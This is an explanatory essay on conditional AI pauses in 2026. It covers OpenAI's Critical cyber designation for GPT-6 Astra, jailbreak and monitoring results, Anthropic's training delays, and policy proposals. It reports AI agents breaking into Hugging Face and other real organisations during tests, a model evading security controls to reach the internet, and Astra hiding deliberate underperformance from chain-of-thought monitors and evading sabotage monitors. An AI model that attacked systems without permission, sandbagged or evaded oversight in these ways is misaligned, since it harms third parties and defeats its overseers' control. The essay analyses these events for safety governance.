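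But OpenAI paused the jobs that broke its new rules and let the others continue. It never announced a halt to all development of Astra. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. That run was for future versions of Astra, and OpenAI restarted it four days before publishing the designation. *Path to Astra* gives no date for the finding that Astra was critical, so it is unclear whether OpenAI knew this when it restarted the run.

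The framework was also only part of the reason for the delay. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, an incident that did not involve Astra. Many of the improvements in isolation and monitoring addressed both problems, and OpenAI might have made them without a Critical threshold.

Whether the remaining work broke the rule depends on two ambiguities in the text. One is when the duty to halt began. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise. OpenAI's rule requires a halt once a model has Critical capability, and extra safeguards when a model is only forecast to reach that level. On a literal reading, the partial pause of 7 August met or exceeded what the framework required.

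It is also unclear what it means to have "specified" safeguards for the Critical level. By 7 August OpenAI was introducing isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger encryption of model weights and monitoring of all of Astra's actions as an agent. If that list was the standard, OpenAI had met the condition for continuing before it made the designation, and the halt never took effect. But none of the three posts presents the list as a completed standard for Critical, and the requirements in *Path to Astra* are mostly goals, such as reliably preventing attackers from using the model for new exploits. The framework's safeguards for High run to several pages. If Critical needed equally detailed safeguards, OpenAI had not published them, and any further development after the designation would be hard to defend unless an adequate internal document existed.

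OpenAI had also said it expected to revise the framework before a model reached Critical, but its announcements don't show that it did. On 18 August it wrote that it "will evolve" the document and needed an approach that went beyond it. When it announced the designation two weeks later, it mentioned no new version. OpenAI had not promised a revision, but readers would have looked there for the standards it used to end the halt.

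### The safeguards OpenAI declared sufficient

OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra attacking systems without permission. To prevent misuse, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests, used classifiers to block dangerous answers, and restricted advanced cyber work to vetted users. To prevent unauthorized attacks, it trained the model to respect limits and used automated monitors that read its reasoning and actions and can stop it.

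In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit with its standard safeguards, and 92% with the permissions of Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders. At first only a small group of testers would have access for advanced work. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the model was limited to defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws. OpenAI offered the stronger abilities so that defenders could find flaws before attackers did.

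On prompts designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, up from 59% for Sol. At that rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would get past Astra's refusals at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and classifiers would also have to miss the answer, but the figure shows why OpenAI could not depend on refusals alone.

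The evidence about unauthorised attacks is harder to interpret. In a simulated version of the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated the system card to clarify that the absence of failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and is less likely to reveal wrongdoing there. When testers told both models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost every case with Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. The system card concludes that OpenAI probably could not reliably catch Astra if it tried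 to underperform in secret.

This does not cast doubt on the cyber designation, because a model cannot fake a working exploit. It matters more for the thresholds that OpenAI said Astra had not reached, including High for AI self-improvement and Critical for biological weapons, because a model can hide an ability. There is no evidence that Astra deliberately did badly on the tests for those thresholds, but a low score is now weaker evidence of safety.

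If testers discovered any ability to undermine OpenAI's safeguards, the framework required OpenAI's case for those safeguards to be robust to it. OpenAI could point out that a monitor with access to both Astra's actions and its reasoning caught every successful attack in another of its tests, and that the worst results came when testers instructed the model to evade detection. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent text. But in some sabotage tests, Astra evaded even the monitor that had access to both its actions and its reasoning. The version of the monitor that OpenAI deployed to customers runs while the model works, so a harmful action can finish before the monitor intervenes. The framework sets no numerical threshold for robustness, so whether the case was robust enough is a matter of judgement.

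eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* made the combination of higher capability and weaker monitoring its main criticism. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) likewise noted that the model raised questions about how safely companies could deploy agents. Neither concern means that OpenAI broke its framework. They are closer to Stein-Perlman's complaint that the company could comply without reaching any stated level of confidence.

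### Who checked?

Outsiders tested parts of OpenAI's case. Irregular measured Astra's cyber abilities, and four private firms tried to break its safeguards. OpenAI let the firms see at which stage the system blocked a request, which should have made attacks easier to develop. None of the firms found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's automated attackers, which could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, did find new jailbreaks that helped with writing exploits. The company says it introduced countermeasures. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra has capabilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not establish whether it can do so in practice.

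OpenAI's leadership, rather than any of these organisations, decided whether the safeguards were sufficient. Staff first wrote an internal report, and the Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation. The leadership appoints the group's members and can act without the group, although OpenAI's board may reverse the leadership's decision. In the 2023 example, by contrast, an independent audit confirmed the safeguards before development continued.

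The three posts name no outside body that verified which jobs had stopped, when they resumed or whether they met the new requirements first. Testing a finished model cannot establish any of this. California's law may not help much either, because OpenAI meets its legal duties through a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. As with Anthropic's RSP, a halt that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore not be enforceable.

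### A pause that worked, or a rule reinterpreted?

OpenAI did not reinterpret the threshold to spare Astra. It applied the wording it had published sixteen months earlier, on evidence it could have disputed. It would have had to announce any use of the clause on rivals to lower its safeguards, and it made no such announcement. By these standards, it treated its condition more consistently than Anthropic, which had relaxed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before having to meet it.

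OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks and used the time to strengthen its protections, so the episode counts as a partial conditional pause. It is not evidence that a company will obey an instruction to halt all further development, because OpenAI treated the instruction as permission to continue wherever its new controls were in place. That reading may have been correct, but outsiders cannot tell without knowing what standard OpenAI used for Critical, when it adopted that standard and what work it allowed to continue.

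Stricter wording would have removed some of the doubt. A rule could name the safeguards in advance and stop all work that makes the model more capable until an outside auditor confirms them. OpenAI's 2023 example came close to this. Such a rule would have been harder to satisfy in under four weeks, and a company expecting to reach the threshold soon would have had more reason to rewrite the rule first.

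## The slowdowns of 2026 and the calls behind them

In 2023 Karnofsky favoured conditional pauses because he thought too few people would accept an immediate one. No country has since paused AI development, so he was right about the most ambitious kind of pause. But smaller stops became common in 2026. Between August and November, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly suspended training or held back models, though a written capability threshold required this only in the case of GPT-6 Astra.

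### What the companies stopped

Anthropic described its summer suspensions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had dropped the next version of Astra. The table leaves out OpenAI's restrictions on Astra itself.

| When (2026) | What stopped | How long | Stated or likely trigger | Kind of trigger | Did work resume? |
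|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning of its latest models | Two weeks | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Incident | Yes |
| Summer, announced 31 August | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training | Its models' break-ins at real organisations during tests | Incident, probably | Training apparently did; unclear for the evaluations |
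| September | OpenAI: most training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Open-ended | A model's unauthorised access to the internet | Incident | Only once OpenAI was confident in new safeguards; it gave no date |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Management's judgement | No new date reported |
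| Autumn | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Classifiers below the standard it wanted | Management's judgement | Not by 30 November |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Security and alignment below a new, higher standard | Management's judgement | Due in January, but Anthropic may extend the delay |

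OpenAI's August pause followed a breach in July. The company was testing the cyber abilities of about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated and thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out.

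According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. This is the likely reason for its own suspensions. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that models from Google, Meta and other companies also escaped their test environments that summer.

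Reports link OpenAI's September pause to different incidents. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, it came after an internal model got around security controls to reach the internet. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

Incidents have an advantage over capability tests because they leave little room to argue about whether a model can do something. Anthropic spent more than nine months in the grey zone over biological weapons, whereas OpenAI stopped some work within weeks of learning what its agents had done. But a company that waits for an incident before stopping would be far too late to prevent the catastrophes Karnofsky had in mind.

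The incidents also exposed a gap in his list of tripwires. All six describe what a model can do, mostly for its users, and a model attacking a company without permission would not in itself trigger any of them. A developer could have followed the list through the summer of 2026 and found no reason to stop.

GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI held it back because of a test result, which worked much like a conditional pause. But OpenAI had published no rule for how reliably a model must stay within its authorised scope, and outsiders could not have predicted or checked the decision.

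### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from a vast dataset. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He denied that any incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay.

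The delay and the halt to releases are separate decisions about different models, though some press reports treated them as one. The halt applies to new frontier models that Anthropic could otherwise have released, and it will last until the company's classifiers are better at catching misuse. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved monitoring. The delay applies to a more powerful generation that Anthropic has not yet trained. Neither decision affects the Claude models already on sale (on the delay, see Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

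*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company was also training sensitive models on isolated computers and had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. In the most popular reply to StanislavKrym's post, a reader argued that these costly measures made the announcement more than a delay.

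Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time. Continuing this research recreates a small version of the compute overhang that worried Karnofsky, because better methods can build up until the large training run begins.

Six weeks is still a serious delay if, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated in October that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, so a six-week delay may now set the company back as much as a three-month delay once would have.

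Anthropic's RSP does not seem to have required the delay. The commitments that Anthropic kept in the February rewrite apply if it is clearly ahead, or if every relevant competitor can show that its own models are safe. A close race against competitors with uncertain safeguards meets neither condition. Anthropic used the freedom to pause that it had spelled out in April, which shows that a company can stop without a binding rule. But Anthropic has published no test that the new model must pass, so it can also end the delay in January by deciding that its security is good enough.

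The delay is a modest test of Karnofsky's argument against pausing unilaterally. In February he had expected a pause to help competitors raise money and to make Anthropic look deluded. But in November Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The company had just completed the largest share offering in history. This is weak evidence, since the shares were also recovering from a fall the week before and investors may have cared more about other news. A six-week delay also hurts a company much less than the kind of pause Karnofsky was discussing, which would last until the company could keep out foreign intelligence services.

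### The employees' letter and the September essay

Employees of AI companies had called for preparations to slow down in a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, asked governments to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. It did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. In 2023, Karnofsky had put most weight on this kind of agreement, that the world should prepare for a pause it might need.

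AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Somebody has to choose that level and find a way to measure it, so pacing has the same difficulty as an RSP. The group's plan put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the group came to think that starting with domestic regulation might be better.

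Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* is more cautious about the letter. It finds evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research but considers it less clear how much this would speed up AI or endanger people. It still recommends preparing. If pacing becomes necessary, it favours a form of if-then commitment in which governments specify thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks, and give companies incentives to respond when they exceed one.

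The breach at Hugging Face strengthened the letter's supporters. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed as they learned about the breach, and that they were right to, given what they had believed about safety and supervision at the leading companies.

On 12 September Amodei published his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. The essay proposed three steps:

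- AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's.
- Democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of AI.
- The United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed to the first step and by November was working with evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. The other two steps depend on governments and competitors.

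Competitors responded quickly. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. In 2023, Amodei had presented a moratorium as an extreme position, and Karnofsky's list of people who would reject a pause included those who put American leadership first. By September 2026, the heads of the companies that provided that leadership were asking to slow down. But their endorsements did not commit any of them to a date, a limit or a particular training run.

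### Amodei's law and the if-then commitment

In his November essay, Amodei still rejects a general pause, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is also a conditional promise, but as with OpenAI's 2023 statement about limiting growth "at some point", outsiders can't tell what evidence would persuade Anthropic to stop.

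He thinks only a law can make every company comply, and he proposes five principles for one. Companies would have to assess risks before each training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and embedded evaluators would watch how companies followed the rules. The other two principles concern speed.

One proposal is a waiting period before a powerful new model is allowed to help build its successor. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which humans play no part. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, since it would slow the self-improvement and give people time to study each model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that exempts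 safety research.

In an invented example, each model helps to build the next one faster, so four successive models take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days, or 225 days in total. A 14-day wait after each of the first three raises the total to 267 days, and a 90-day wait raises it to 495, if no work on the next model can happen during the wait. The effect grows as development speeds up. A 90-day wait makes a 120-day cycle less than twice as long, but a 15-day cycle seven times as long. In practice the effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older models.

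Unlike an if-then commitment, the waiting period applies to every model that advances the frontier, and nobody has to show that the model is dangerous. Regulators could therefore enforce it while the evidence was still ambiguous. But it ends after a fixed time unless the agency intervenes, even if the problems found have not been solved.

Under the remaining principle, pacing the frontier, the government could either cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and development or block the training and deployment of new models until safeguards match their capabilities. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, because it would give companies a reason to make their models safer. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a federal body, could decide when a pause was warranted.

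Amodei's preferred version resembles the original idea of an RSP, with the government in place of the developer. It would fix two faults that critics found in 2023, because a company would no longer judge its own case and its domestic competitors would face the same rule. It would not settle how much evidence the regulator needs to stop a company.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also called for limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits could rise over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The company also said it would rather never build superintelligence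 than surrender humanity's control over its future.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests a way to set the limits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, a short piece of text, so it is low when the model gives the correct token a high probability. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to each correct token.

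| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token, if the logarithms are natural |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The improvements look small, but Pachocki argues that new abilities have repeatedly appeared as the score fell, and that nobody could have predicted which ones. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current method of reading a model's chain of thought, which OpenAI had found less reliable with Astra than with the model before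 it.

This is an if-then commitment with an unusual condition, a limit on general predictive ability. Each of Karnofsky's tripwires covers a particular danger, so they miss dangers that nobody has listed, as Campos complained. A general limit could stop development before anyone knew what the next model would be able to do. It might also stop a harmless model, and people who doubt the risks would need to be persuaded that a fall from 0.71 to 0.69 justifies a halt.

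A perplexity limit would also miss some progress. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit while improving its models in other ways. Karnofsky had the same worry about pauses that don't cover post-training enhancements. Companies would also need to test on the same text, because OpenAI's published scores were measured on its own internal code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief doesn't think different companies' scores are directly comparable, and that Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date.

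Perplexity may still be a better measure for pacing AI development than computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure but preferred it to compute, since much of the recent acceleration came from using compute more efficiently. A compute limit would miss those gains, while perplexity reflects at least the ones made in pretraining.

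### The case for stopping now

Supporters of an immediate halt have also narrowed their demand since 2023. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, but it does not ask developers to stop training every model more capable than the current best.

OpenAI's new position sounds similar, since the company says it would forgo superintelligence if the alternative were losing control. But OpenAI proposes industry standards under which developers demonstrate their safeguards, while the statement would keep the prohibition in place until scientists generally agreed that superintelligence was safe to build and the public consented.

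Pachocki's own forecasts support the case for a halt. He expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse and models to get better at recognising tests. He also thinks a burst of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and doubts that alignment and monitoring will improve fast enough to use those advances safely. Unlike an immediate halt, a conditional pause depends on detecting the condition that triggers it. In the earlier invented scenario, where few people accept an immediate pause but 60% adopt and honour a conditional one, the conditional pause loses its advantage if the chance of detection falls below about 11%.

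Advocates of a halt have also done more work on enforcement. Under one proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, restrict dangerous research and track AI chips to verify compliance. People could keep using present-day AI. The plan restricts research as well as training, which addresses the overhang that made Karnofsky doubt partial pauses. But China and the United States would have to accept intrusive checks on an industry each wants to lead, and Amodei's objection about authoritarian states applies if either cheats or refuses.

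Campaigners in 2026 have put pressure on companies as well as governments. Nolan reports that on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke at the protest. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer. A 14-day wait still allows what people who want a ban most oppose, which is using the new model to help build the next one. The trial period is also less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose.

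### Competitors and the US government

Google was among the companies whose leaders backed a slowdown in September, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Freedom Bunker, a partisan site hostile to Amodei's plan, reports that Google then released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google may have trained those models before September, so their release dates are an imperfect measure of its speed. Still, Google launched new models after endorsing a slowdown and while Anthropic was holding its own back, roughly as Karnofsky expected competitors to do.

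Freedom Bunker also quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He objected that it discusses aligning AI at length but not how to restrain the officials who could switch it off. He also expected rules for frontier developers to favour large companies that can afford many lawyers. His objection about large companies is less persuasive against a rule that would stop them from training, though they could still help decide when it applied. His objection about officials applies even more strongly to a global halt, which would give them more power for longer.

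President Trump rejected the September appeals within two days. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, and called those asking for a slowdown a negative force. Garekar writes that Trump saw AI mainly as a contest with China, and that he and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

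The administration has accepted some oversight. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the voluntary White House accord on superintelligence. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into systems in unexpected ways, so they address the kind of incident that led to the summer's pauses. None of the announced measures would require a company to stop training.

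Voters may be more concerned about AI than the president is. In the November midterm elections, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The polls that campaigners cited in 2023 found wide support for limits on AI, but they could not show whether people cared enough to vote on the issue. The exit poll suggests that many Americans now do.

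The finding doesn't show that people want a pause, because it combines AI with data centres and so includes those who are mainly worried about electricity prices or a building near their home. Noahpinion warns that this kind of anger could produce badly reasoned laws, such as broad bans on new data centres. Such a ban could become the kind of harmful partial pause that Karnofsky describes, since companies could build abroad and keep improving their algorithms at home.

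The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that the election has made safety legislation more likely, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, has promised to make AI regulation a priority. But Trump can veto any bill that blocks training. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them.
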